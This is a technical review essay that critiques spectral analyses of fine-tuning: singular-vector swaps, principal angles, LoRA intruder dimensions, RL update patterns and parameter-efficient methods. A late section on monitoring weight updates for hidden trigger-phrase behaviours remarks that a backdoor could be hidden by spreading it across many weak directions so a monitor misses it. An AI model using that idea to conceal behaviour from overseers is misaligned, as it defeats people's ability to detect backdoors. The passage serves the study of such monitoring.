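Picking the SFT checkpoint with the best score adds a bias, because the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high. A table of early checkpoints, apparently LLaMA's, gives OOD scores between 13.2% and 17.5% from checkpoint 60 to 150, with an average of 15.6%. The score after RL was 15.4%, so RL restored nearly all of the average OOD performance but ended about two points below the peak. The conclusion that RL rarely beats the best SFT checkpoint therefore depends partly on comparing one RL score with the highest of many SFT scores.

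### What swapping values and vectors can show

Jin and colleagues measured the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in one LLaMA layer and found changes of at most 0.005. They then swapped singular values and singular vectors between checkpoints. Replacing the singular values of the model from the end of SFT with those from the earlier, best SFT checkpoint had a negligible effect on accuracy, while replacing only the singular vectors changed accuracy much more. Swaps between the end of SFT and the end of RL showed the same pattern. They concluded that the rotation of singular vectors matters more in fine-tuning than the singular values.

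Writing out the swap shows why this doesn't follow. Let the old matrix be W = UΣVᵀ and the new one W′ = U′Σ′V′ᵀ. A matrix with the old vectors and the new values is

UΣ′Vᵀ = W + U(Σ′ − Σ)Vᵀ

If no singular value changed by more than 0.005, a hybrid with the old singular vectors and the new singular values differs from the old matrix by at most 0.005 in the operator norm. Restoring the old vectors therefore almost rebuilds the old matrix, including whatever it did well. Similarly, restoring the old values changes the new matrix by at most 0.005 in the operator norm, so it changes the layer's output by at most 0.005 times the length of the input.

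For a random update to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, restoring the original singular values would undo about 1.6% of the update, measured by Frobenius norm, while restoring the original singular vectors would undo nearly all of it. Restoring the vectors should therefore have a far larger effect, whether or not rotation has any special role.

The swap tests show that changes in the singular values alone do not explain the change in accuracy. If SFT and RL had worked by strengthening or weakening existing modes, restoring the old values would have undone their effects, and it did not. But if the values are practically fixed, any change to the matrix has to appear in the singular vectors, so saying that rotation causes forgetting adds little to saying that changing the weights causes it.

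The experiment also does not show whether modes with large singular values matter more than modes with small ones, because it concerns only how much the values changed during fine-tuning. A mode could be essential because its singular value is large and has stayed large.

The figures in the draft fit the simpler account. Jin and colleagues put the SFT model's vectors into the RL model, and LLaMA's OOD accuracy fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. They took this as unequivocal proof that the directions found by RL are essential. But the edit should have nearly recreated the SFT model, which scored 9.0%, and the difference between 10.6% and 9.0% is within the noise. Qwen fell from 19.8% to 19.0%, and its SFT model scored 17.1%.

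The draft also had a theoretical argument for why fine-tuning would tend to rotate matrices instead of changing their singular values. If one matrix feeds directly into another, training can rotate the first and apply the opposite rotation to the second, leaving their product unchanged to first order. The draft claimed that this adds much less to the weight decay penalty than changing the singular values does. But both changes are proportional to the learning rate η, so their squared sizes are both proportional to η². A larger problem is that rotations that cancel can't explain a change in accuracy, since the model still computes the same function. The revised paper omits the argument.

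Testing whether rotation itself is a cause requires updates of equal size that rotate the chosen vectors by different amounts. For example, one could remove the part of the update that rotates the top 100 modes, separately remove a random part with the same norm, and compare the effects on OOD accuracy. If the first removal restored much more accuracy, that would be stronger evidence that rotating those modes caused the loss.

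### Restoring part of the model

The revised paper also reports swaps that restored only some layers or some ranks. In LLaMA, OOD accuracy recovered when the swap restored the singular vectors of the first 10 layers, and again when it reached the last five layers. Restoring the top 768 singular vectors in every layer also helped, as did restoring the last 1,024. Qwen's OOD accuracy stayed fairly stable in both sweeps. Accuracy under the training rule fell substantially once the swap covered the first 30 layers in LLaMA or the first 15 in Qwen. In the sweep over ranks, it fell substantially once the swap covered the top 2,560 singular vectors in LLaMA or the top 2,048 in Qwen. Jin and colleagues conclude that OOD ability depends heavily on the first and last layers, and on the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values.

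These sweeps were cumulative, so they give weak evidence about the last layers and the smallest modes. The sweep restored the last 1,024 vectors only after restoring all the others. That final step completes the return to the best SFT checkpoint, so OOD accuracy should recover there whatever the smallest modes do. Restoring only those modes would test their effect.

Swapping the singular vectors of only some ranks can also create a matrix that resembles neither checkpoint. In the near-tie from the previous section, the update added 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of diag(1.01, 1). If you restore only the first mode's vectors, the two modes are no longer perpendicular, and the hybrid differs from the updated matrix by 0.76 in Frobenius norm, while the whole update had a norm of 0.014. Restoring both modes' vectors would have given a matrix within 0.009 of the original.

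Only modes that mix across the cut-off cause this error, but a large matrix can have many of them. For a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with a small random update, the first-order formulas give an error about as large as the whole update when the cut is in the middle of the spectrum. A dip in accuracy at intermediate ranks could therefore come from the mismatch between old and new modes. Because accuracy is guaranteed to recover at the end of the sweep, such a dip would make both ends of the spectrum look important even if neither was.

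A cleaner experiment would remove part of the update instead of exchanging singular vectors. If the columns of Uₖ and Vₖ are the top k singular vectors of the old matrix, subtracting UₖUₖᵀΔWVₖVₖᵀ from the new matrix removes the part of the update that acts within the top k directions and adds nothing. Varying k would show how accuracy depends on that part of the update, and repeating the subtraction with random directions would provide a control.

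The layer-wise swaps don't have this difficulty, because each one nearly restores complete matrices. They are reasonable evidence that undoing the updates in LLaMA's early layers brings back some OOD accuracy. But this evidence is about layers, and simply rolling back the same layers would have provided it without any SVD.

### When the singular values do change

He and Cao found that singular values scaled almost uniformly in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, sometimes by much larger amounts. The table gives the average ratio of new to old values for the largest 90% of singular values.

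| Base model | Attention output, instruction-tuned | Value matrix, reasoning model | Attention output, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.40 |

The most striking result is the growth of 36% to 41% in the reasoning models' attention-output matrices, which Jin and colleagues left out of their analysis of the query, key, value and MLP matrices. Jin and colleagues also measured changes within one short training run, while He and Cao compared released models. Singular values may stay constant in the card-game models, but they don't always do so during fine-tuning.

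The growth probably isn't scale that moved over from the value matrices. In the table, the value matrices shrank by at most 5%, so the product of the two matrices still grew by roughly 29% to 40%, assuming their directions stayed matched. A smaller gain in the preceding normalisation layer could offset this growth, so a full check would have to include those gains.

He and Cao interpret the scaling as a kind of temperature control, where temperature is a number that sets how flat or concentrated a probability distribution is. This works for the query and key matrices, because scaling them scales every attention score. Scaling the attention-output matrix instead enlarges the attention result that the layer adds to the token's main vector, without changing that layer's attention scores. He and Cao suggest that this makes the model more confident in a few tokens and less likely to end its answer,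 but the scaling ratios alone aren't enough to establish that.

Their value swap doesn't show whether the overall growth in singular values mattered, because they rescaled the old values to match the new ones. For the attention-output matrices of the reasoning models, they multiplied the base model's singular values by 1.4 before inserting them. This restored the shape of the old spectrum but kept the growth in its overall size. The models performed about as well as before on many tests, which shows that the detailed changes in shape weren't essential.

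Even these rescaled swaps sometimes affected performance. Because He and Cao rounded their scaling factors, the swap made the attention-output matrices in the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model about 3% larger and the value matrices about 5% larger. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on GSM8K rose from 62.7% to 72.3%, while its average answer shortened from 729 to 451 tokens, so it may have gained by finishing more answers within the token limit. But the Llama reasoning model also improved, from 60.2% to 68.7%, although its answers became slightly longer.

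He and Cao's control experiment gives the clearest evidence that singular values matter. When they inserted the singular values of a separately pretrained Qwen model, accuracy fell to 0% on all four benchmarks. Those values averaged about 63% to 73% of the base model's, depending on the type of matrix, and the ratio wasn't uniform. Replacing singular values can therefore destroy the model, though it has little effect when the new values are close to the old ones.

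The two studies agree less about rotation than their conclusions suggest. He and Cao found that most old and new singular vectors of similar rank still matched closely, and they wrote that this supports seeing post-training as a perturbation of the pretrained model. Any small perturbation would produce the coordinated turning of input and output vectors that they report, as explained in the previous section.

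### Angles that match unrelated matrices

Jin and colleagues measured much larger rotations. They calculated principal angles between the base model's singular vectors and those of the fine-tuned models, using every singular vector. The angles started at 25 to 30 degrees and rose smoothly to 90, and the curves for SFT and RL coincided. The draft shows this for the up-projection in LLaMA's first layer, and the revised paper describes the same pattern for the first layer's key matrix.

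Random subspaces would give almost the same curves. The key matrix is 1,024 by 4,096, so its input directions span 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions. The angles between two unrelated subspaces of that size run from 30 to 90 degrees. The up-projection is 14,336 by 4,096, and its output directions span 4,096 of 14,336 dimensions, so the angles would run from about 25 to 90 degrees. The two curves would also coincide if both fine-tuned matrices had been compared with something unrelated.

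An angle of 25 degrees also implies a very large update. Each row of the fine-tuned key matrix lies in the subspace spanned by the matrix's input directions. If every direction in that subspace is at least 25 degrees away from the old subspace, at least 42% of each row's length (the sine of 25 degrees) lies outside the old subspace. The original matrix has no component there, so the update must have supplied it, and the update's Frobenius norm must be at least 42% of the fine-tuned matrix's. The instruction-tuning updates that Altaf measured were at most 13%. An update of 42% that leaves all the singular values within 0.005 of their original values is mathematically possible but would be remarkable.

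Another table in the revised paper shows far smaller rotations of the input vectors. After SFT, the angle is 0.0000 degrees for the top 1 to 8 vectors, 0.69 for the top 32 and 0.88 for the top 384, but 13.9 for the top 512. The zeros may just be a rounding effect, since 32-bit arithmetic rounds the cosine of an angle below about 0.01 degrees to 1.

The table and the curve cannot both describe the same matrix in the same comparison. The top 384 input directions are part of the full set, so if any of them turned by less than 1 degree, the smallest angle for the full set must also be below 1 degree, not 25. The table and the curve might describe different matrices, layers, models or runs, but the table has no labels for any of these.

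The table also leaves out which principal angle it reports, which affects how to read the jump at rank 512. If it is the largest angle, a near-tie between singular values at the cut-off could explain the jump. If it is the mean, the 128 additional angles would have to average at least 53 degrees, so a large part of the subspace would have moved.

The curves may still be correct, since a very large update to those matrices could produce them. An error in loading or matching the weights could also produce them. The agreement with random subspaces is a reason to rerun the calculation and report the norm of the update with the results. Until someone does, the curves shouldn't count as evidence that SFT and RL rotate weights in the same way.

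### Training with the top directions protected

Jin and colleagues also tried to prevent forgetting by protecting the top singular directions during SFT. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix, they replaced it with

(I − UₖUₖᵀ)G(I − VₖVₖᵀ)

before each step. This removes any part of the gradient that reads from one of the top k input directions or writes to one of the top k output directions. They compared protected and ordinary SFT at 12 checkpoints. The table shows a selection of their accuracies, in per cent.

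| Checkpoint | OOD, ordinary | OOD, protected | Training rule, ordinary | Training rule, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.2 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 |
| 400 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 37.6 | 36.2 |
| 700 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 58.1 | 60.7 |
| 800 | 6.0 | 11.5 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 66.7 | 70.4 |
| 1,100 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| 1,200 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

OOD accuracy was higher with protection at nine of the 12 checkpoints, the same at checkpoint 700, and lower at checkpoints 100 and 1,100. The average gain was 1.6 points. Most of the individual differences, including both decreases, are within the noise, and the largest gain, at checkpoint 800, is the most likely to be partly due to chance.

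Protected SFT reached 66.7% accuracy under the training rule at checkpoint 800, and ordinary SFT reached the same accuracy at checkpoint 1,000. At those checkpoints, OOD accuracy was 11.5% for protected SFT and 6.0% for ordinary SFT. Protected SFT had lagged under the training rule at every checkpoint up to 600, but this comparison counts against the idea that protection helped only by slowing learning. It is the best evidence in the paper that protecting these directions might help, although it comes from one pair of runs.

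The projection removes the part of the update that changes the top k singular values as well as the part that rotates their directions, so the experiment doesn't isolate rotation. Protecting k random directions on each side would show whether the top directions are special or whether restricting the update in any similar way would help.

Jin and colleagues are fairly open about these limits. They call the protected version preliminary and say that the swap and protection experiments do not provide a complete causal theory. They think changes in the model's internal representations, training noise, reward design, the data mixture and the way the model generates answers could all contribute. They also acknowledge that their densest series of checkpoints comes from controlled tasks and that larger training runs might behave differently.

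*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a follow-up from some of the same researchers, replaces the hard projection with a penalty on the squared size of UₖᵀΔWVₖ, usually with k = 768. Despite the name, the penalty limits changes to the top k singular values as well as rotation among the top k directions. It omits the parts of the update that turn those directions towards the rest, so the protected subspace as a whole can still turn.

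The follow-up trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six OOD benchmarks. The penalty raised the average only slightly over ordinary SFT, from 43.3 to 43.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 52.7 to 53.4 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 41.1 to 42.8 for Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen2.5-3B had scored 47.3 before SFT, so the penalty prevented about a quarter of its loss. Llama had scored 41.6 before SFT, so ordinary SFT caused no overall OOD loss for the penalty to prevent.

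The follow-up offers some direct evidence that the loss is sensitive to directions with large singular values. In the first attention layer of each model, the block formed by the top input and output directions made up 5% of the possible changes to the matrix but contained about 20% of the squared gradient. This is four times its share, but most of the squared gradient was still outside the block.

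With k at its maximum, the penalty becomes the squared norm of the whole update. It then keeps the weights close to their starting values without using the SVD, so this version is the natural control for the claim about singular directions. In the follow-up, protecting too many ranks hindered learning of the new task, but a larger block also makes the total penalty stronger. A fair comparison would retune the penalty's strength for each k until all versions learned the mathematics equally well, then compare their OOD scores with those from a randomly chosen block of the same size.

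## Finding where fine-tuning writes in the spectrum

Protecting a matrix's leading singular directions can help only if fine-tuning would otherwise change them. Studies seem to conflict on which part of the spectrum fine-tuning changes. Low-rank fine-tuning appears to add new directions at the top, reinforcement learning appears to make its changes away from the top, and full fine-tuning leaves the top largely unchanged in some models and alters it heavily in others. Some of the conflict arises because the fine-tuned matrix W + ΔW and the update ΔW have different spectra, so a direction can rank first in one and low in the other.

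### Two spectra with different rankings

Suppose fine-tuning adds ΔW = diag(0, 0, 2) to W = diag(10, 5, 1), which gives diag(10, 5, 3). The third direction is the only one that changed, so it has the largest singular value in ΔW, but it still has the smallest in the fine-tuned matrix.

In a large matrix, a new direction has to be fairly strong before it shows up in the spectrum at all. Take a random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with σ̃ = 1, whose singular values end at 2, and add a single mode in a random direction. The random-matrix formulas used earlier for signal and noise give these values:

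| Strength of the added mode | Share of W's norm | Largest singular value of W + ΔW | Squared cosine with the added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 2.00 | Near 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 4.25 | 0.94 |

The added mode ranks first in ΔW in every row, but in the first row it isn't visible in the fine-tuned matrix. A trained matrix usually has larger top singular values than a random one, so a new direction would need to be even stronger to rank first in a trained matrix.

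Whether fine-tuning adds visible new directions to W depends on how concentrated the update is as well as how large it is. An update of total norm 2 has a strength of 2 if it is all in one mode. If it is split equally among 16 modes, each has a strength of only 0.5, and none stands out in W + ΔW. A random full-rank update of the same norm has a largest singular value of about 0.06.

### Intruder dimensions

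Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes W and learns ΔW = (α/r)BA, where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a scaling constant. By design, the update has at most r modes.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. They took the top k output singular vectors of each fine-tuned matrix, usually the top ten, and calculated each one's cosine with every output singular vector of the original matrix. They counted a vector as an intruder dimension if its largest cosine was below a threshold ε, and added up the counts over all the matrices in the model.

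LoRA models had many intruders, at ranks up to 256 in LLaMA2-7B and up to 16 in RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model. Full fine-tuning produced almost none in the top ten, even with ε between 0.6 and 0.9. A LoRA of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none and closely resembled full fine-tuning.

Other experiments in the study fit the idea that concentration is what matters. Shuttleworth and colleagues normally set α to twice the rank. When they fixed it at 8, LoRA produced intruders at every rank, and the updates of high-rank models used far fewer directions. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and so did more training data at rank 8, but the random seed made almost no difference. During training, an intruder's singular value grew and moved up the ranking.

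Training only B, with A frozen and all of A's singular values set to one, produced far fewer intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute this to how multiplying B by A amplifies differences between modes. For example, if B and A each scale one mode by 4 and another by 1, and the modes line up, BA scales them by 16 and 1.

Singular vectors with nearly equal singular values can mix, so some vectors that pass the threshold for intruders are not new. With ε = 0.5, an even mixture of five original vectors counts as an intruder. When Shuttleworth and colleagues extended the count to lower-ranked vectors, LoRA generally still had more intruders than full fine-tuning, but in LLaMA2-7B trained on code the two methods looked very similar. They suggest this is because moving from ordinary language to code requires an unusually large change.

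### Do intruders cause forgetting?

Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa as the loss on a sample of its pretraining text. In one set of LoRA runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97. In LLaMA2-7B, the correlation was 0.59. The number of intruders was not significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task in either model.

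Higher learning rates and longer training also make the update larger, which could increase both the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting. Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders but generally forgot more than LoRA models, even at the same task accuracy. Intruders therefore can't be the main cause of forgetting in general, though they might explain why some LoRA models forget more than others.

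To test for causation, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular value of the highest-ranking intruder in each matrix that had one. The table shows some of the results as percentage changes from the unedited fine-tuned model. Forgetting is the increase in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

| Model and task | LoRA rank | Strength kept | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
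| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 70% | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 70% | −0.6% | −11.0% |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 1 | 10% | −18.7% | −13.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 30% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 70% | −2.7% | −28.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 30% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | 70% | +0.3% | −4.3% |

Moderately shrinking an intruder usually lowered accuracy only slightly and removed a noticeable part of the forgetting. Nearly deleting one could seriously hurt performance on the task, so these directions carry some of what the model learned. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank a neighbouring singular vector that came from pretraining and had a similar singular value. This increased forgetting, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking just any large mode.

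The control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that shrinking an intruder undoes part of the update. With rank-one LoRA, a strong intruder contains most of its matrix's update, so keeping 70% of the intruder is close to keeping 70% of ΔW. If the pretraining loss is near a minimum at the original weights, it rises with the square of the distance from them, and shrinking the whole update to 70% would reduce forgetting by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Shrinking the intruders to 70% reduced forgetting by 9% to 29% in the three rank-one RoBERTa models, so partly reversing the update could account for the whole effect. A fairer test would shrink all of ΔW until task accuracy fell as much as it did from shrinking the intruders, then compare the forgetting.

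Intruders also accumulated when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before the next task. Low-rank LoRA had the most intruders and lost the most accuracy on earlier tasks, while full fine-tuning lost the least. This is the setting where the proposed explanation fits the comparison between the two methods, although the accumulated updates may also have differed in size.

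Counting intruders needs no data. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest using the count to choose between two models that do equally well on the new task, preferring the one with fewer intruders. This seems reasonable for two LoRA models trained with similar recipes. But if one is a LoRA model and the other is fully fine-tuned, this rule would usually pick the fully fine-tuned model after training on a single task, and that model forgot more in their experiments.

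### Other ways to define and avoid intruders

In *VeFA*, Wang and colleagues define intruders using subspaces instead of individual vectors. They take the top r₀ output directions of W, where r₀ is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share of W's squared norm. A unit-length output direction of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its projection onto the subspace spanned by those r₀ directions has a squared length below a threshold. An even mixture of five of those directions no longer counts as an intruder, because its projection has a squared length of 1.

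The baseline for the new threshold is the expected squared projection of a random direction onto the leading r₀ singular vectors. In n dimensions this is r₀/n, or 0.5 when r₀ is 2,048 and n is 4,096. The definition would also count small modes as intruders before any fine-tuning, because the singular vectors of a full-rank matrix ranked below r₀ have no projection onto the leading ones. Wang and colleagues avoid this by treating the original matrix as if it had only r₀ modes. This leaves out the small modes, which the deletion experiments on BERT and Pythia showed can matter.

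VeFA fine-tunes a layer by multiplying each of its inputs by a learned factor, so the layer's outputs stay in the space that W's columns span. If W is square and has full rank, that space contains every possible output, so the restriction matters only when W has more outputs than inputs or is close to low rank. Wang and colleagues report that VeFA performs about as well as LoRA and consistently forgets less. But for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, VeFA trains only 4,096 numbers, compared with 65,536 for LoRA at rank 8, so it may forget less simply because it can change W less.

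*Beyond LoRA* (Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues, 2026) restricts the update differently. Its Cheap LoRA method trains only B and fixes A so that the update uses only r of the layer's input numbers. The fixed A has singular values of one, as in the experiment where Shuttleworth and colleagues found far fewer intruders, so Cheap LoRA might also produce few. Intruders are still possible, because the intruder test applies to output directions and B can still write in any direction.

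Cadenhead and colleagues compared 11 fine-tuning methods across 10 pretrained models and 14 datasets, and found that such sparse updates remained competitive with other methods that train the same number of parameters. They also analysed the spectra and loss landscapes of the fine-tuned models, and concluded that measures of generalisation error are a more consistent guide than the commonly used analytical tools. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing models by intruder counts.

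### Does reinforcement learning avoid the principal directions?

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check each answer, changes weights away from the principal directions, whereas SFT targets them. Their main measure compares the matrix entries whose stored value changed during training with the "principal weights", the entries with the largest absolute values when only the matrix's top k modes are kept. If RL were equally likely to change any entry, the principal weights' share of the changed entries would equal their share of all entries, but in most layers it was lower.

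Principal weights are individual entries, and an update can avoid them while following the top singular direction closely. Suppose the top mode has u = v = (0.8, 0.6), so the entries of uvᵀ are 0.64, 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36, and only the largest counts as principal. An update that leaves this entry unchanged and changes the other three in proportion to their values avoids the principal weights, but 59% of its squared norm lies along the top mode. A direct test would compare the share of ΔW's squared norm in the block formed by the top input and output directions with the block's share of the matrix.

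Rounding makes the comparison harder to interpret, because bf16 storage spaces large numbers further apart than small ones. Adding 0.0001 changes the stored value of a weight of 0.02 but not of 0.08. Principal weights tend to be large, so an update of equal size everywhere would seem to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changed small weights more often than chance would predict. They think rounding amplifies the pattern but doesn't cause it, and point out that training keeps its running totals in 32-bit precision.

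Removing the small entries from the set of principal weights reduced its overlap with RL's changes even further. Rounding alone would also produce this drop, because the remaining entries are larger and need larger changes to register. Comparing principal and non-principal weights of the same size would test whether rounding explains the drop.

Zhu and colleagues also found that RL changes similar entries in different runs. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of entries that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In one block, this share averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance if every entry were equally likely to change. Small weights register changes more easily in every run, which would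 account for some of the extra agreement.

To test causation, they changed coordinates without changing the model's function, as described earlier for attention heads. In two layers of a 4-billion-parameter model, they rotated the coordinates that the value and output matrices share, and in one of those layers they also reordered the heads. In these layers, the entries that RL changed overlapped only at chance level with those changed in an ordinary run, while the overlap stayed high in the untouched layers. They take this as strong evidence that the pretrained model's geometry steers the updates.

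However, the rotation leaves the singular values unchanged and turns the singular vectors on only one side of each matrix. It mainly destroys the correspondence between entry positions in the two runs. Even the same RL update, expressed in the new coordinates, would change different entries. The experiment therefore shows that the pattern depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, not that singular directions steer the training. A better test would rotate the update back before comparing the runs.

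The theory in *The Path Not Taken* starts from the observation that each RL step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. For a fixed change in these probabilities, weights can move ten times as far in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature, so updates plausibly favour flat directions. However, the evidence linking high curvature to principal weights comes from earlier perturbation experiments, not from the theory. The theory's other results limit how far singular values and subspaces can move, but these limits apply to any small update. *ISO* found that RL changed the singular values about as much as a random update did.

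Zhu and colleagues report the same spectral pattern in models trained with DPO and SimPO, two methods that learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These methods can use a fixed set of pairs, without new answers from the model being trained. The pattern may therefore come from small updates in general rather than from the kind of RL the theory describes.

Freezing some of the weights during RL gives more direct evidence about function. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after Zhu and colleagues trained only some of its weights.

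| Weights trained | Share of parameters | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Smallest | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or smallest | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training the principal weights was the worst choice both times, and training the non-principal half did as well as training a random 74%. This supports the claim that the principal weights are less useful for RL, but the differences are small. Nearly all of the 1.5-point gap between the last two rows at 500 steps comes from AIME24, which has only 30 problems. Choosing weights by size alone, without an SVD, worked about as well as the combined rule while training fewer parameters. The size of a weight may therefore explain these results better than its relation to the top singular directions.

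### Preserving the leading directions or replacing them

A fine-tuned model can keep the pretrained model's leading singular vectors either because the new task uses them or because the update was too small to rotate them. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, and argue that pretraining creates a spectral basis that later tasks reuse. They also swapped the top 30 singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned on different tasks, and performance didn't fall significantly and sometimes rose. The swap tests how the vectors affect performance, but like their replacement test, it is weak evidence for reuse if the vectors had barely rotated.

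They also report that models pretrained on more data kept their leading vectors more stable when trained further. We would expect this if the new task reused those vectors. But a better-pretrained model may also need a smaller update, which would keep the vectors stable whether or not the task used them.

Yu and colleagues' strongest functional evidence comes from training only within the leading directions. They wrote each weight matrix as U(Σ + A)Vᵀ and trained only the top-left k-by-k block of A, with all other entries zero. With 0.2% of its parameters trainable, the language model DeBERTa-V3 performed about as well on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as it did with other parameter-efficient methods. The leading subspaces are therefore sufficient for learning these tasks, but the result doesn't show that ordinary fine-tuning uses them or that random directions would do worse.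 The off-diagonal entries of the block can also rotate the leading singular vectors among themselves, although Yu and colleagues describe the vectors as frozen.

Fine-tuning changed the top singular directions much more in models of satellite images. In *Reuse or Relearn?*, Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned Earth-observation models and measured how well the top 32 singular directions survived. Their score is the average squared cosine of the principal angles between the original and fine-tuned subspaces, over both the input and output sides. It is 1 if the subspaces are unchanged, and about 0.03 for unrelated subspaces of a 1,024-dimensional space. Across the Earth-observation benchmarks, the score averaged 0.54 in attention layers and 0.55 in MLP layers, while ordinary image models such as CLIP stayed close to 1 on their own benchmarks.

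The Earth-observation updates were much larger, but size alone doesn't explain the difference. Turkoglu and colleagues found that random updates of the same norm changed the leading subspaces far less than fine-tuning did. This could be because the real updates were concentrated in a few directions. A comparison with random updates that have the same singular values would test this explanation.

To test whether the models needed these rotations, Turkoglu and colleagues also trained them with singular-value fine-tuning, which changes the singular values but none of the singular vectors. The table gives some results, with size and overlap measured in the attention layers. The score is accuracy for TimeMatch, and for MADOS and PASTIS it measures how well the predicted image regions match the true ones.

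| Model and benchmark | Update size relative to W | Subspace overlap | Score, full fine-tuning | Score, singular values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL4EO-MAE, MADOS | 0.14 | 0.93 | 46.1 | 41.9 |
| TerraMind, MADOS | 0.20 | 0.89 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| CROMA, MADOS | 0.45 | 0.55 | 63.6 | 64.4 |
| CROMA, PASTIS | 0.91 | 0.24 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| CROMA, TimeMatch | 1.33 | 0.12 | 85.6 | 73.7 |

On PASTIS, a crop-mapping task, full fine-tuning replaced most of CROMA's leading subspaces, yet keeping every singular vector fixed gave almost the same score. The model didn't need the large rotation to reach that score. On TimeMatch, which classifies crops from a series of images, adjusting only the singular values lost 12 points for CROMA and between 11 and 16 for three other models, so some change of direction was apparently necessary. Measuring how far the directions turned therefore doesn't show whether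 the task required them to turn.

A high overlap score also doesn't mean that a model performs well. On MADOS, SSL4EO-MAE preserved its leading subspaces best but had the lowest task score. On PASTIS, the image model DINOv3 had an overlap of 0.91, compared with 0.40 for its predecessor DINOv2, but its task score was only slightly higher, at 33.6 compared with 31.5. Turkoglu and colleagues warn that a high overlap can also mean that the model adapted too little, so they interpret it together with task performance.

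They also measured the effective rank of ΔW, which reflects how many directions the update spreads over. It can change a great deal while the top directions of W stay mostly the same. When the weather model Aurora was fine-tuned at its original resolution, the effective rank of its attention updates was 15% of the maximum, and the top 32 directions of W before and after fine-tuning had an overlap of 0.99. With fine-tuning for forecasts on a finer grid, the effective rank was 53%, but the overlap was still 0.90.

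### Reading new behaviour from the update

The spectrum of ΔW can also help show what a model learned from fine-tuning. *Watch the Weights* (2025) introduces a method for monitoring and controlling fine-tuned language models by analysing ΔW. The method is meant to reveal hidden capabilities and risks without access to the training data, even when only a model's weights are public.

The leading singular vectors of ΔW are a natural place to look for what fine-tuning changed, because subtracting the original weights removes the large components from pretraining. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase, which adds one mode of strength 0.5 to the random matrix from the start of this section. Suppose also that the rest of the update resembles noise with 5% of W's norm. The noise has singular values up to 0.1, so the new mode is the largest in ΔW by about a factor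 of five. In W + ΔW, it doesn't stand out, because the other singular values run up to 2.

A monitor could record how strongly a layer's activations point along such a direction on ordinary text, then raise an alarm when a new prompt produces a value far outside the recorded range. Someone would still have to identify the behaviour, either by looking at the prompts that trigger the alarm or by changing the activation along that direction and seeing how the model's answers change.

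A direction's rank in ΔW still measures only its importance in weight space. The strongest new direction could be an unimportant change of answer format, while a dangerous behaviour ranks lower. A few strong directions don't prove that a model learned anything coherent, as Altaf's scrambled-text updates showed. Someone might also be able to hide a behaviour by spreading it across many directions. Splitting the mode of strength 0.5 evenly into 100 perpendicular modes would give each a strength of 0.05, too weak to stand out from the noise in ΔW.

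A monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose it catches every trigger and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary prompts. With a million ordinary prompts and 100 triggers, it raises about 10,100 alarms, 99% of them false.

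## Training, rescaling or merging chosen parts of the spectrum

If singular values ranked directions by importance, they should help an engineer decide which ones to train. Two well-known variants of LoRA use them for this but make opposite choices. PiSSA starts from the directions with the largest singular values and MiLoRA from those with the smallest, and both papers report better results than ordinary LoRA. Two other methods change the singular values themselves, one by learning new ones and the other by making them all equal.

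### Opposite starting points

Ordinary LoRA starts with a random A and a B of zeros, so the update BA is zero at first. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, start from the top r modes of W instead. They split each singular value evenly between the two matrices:

B = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A = √ΣᵣVᵣᵀ

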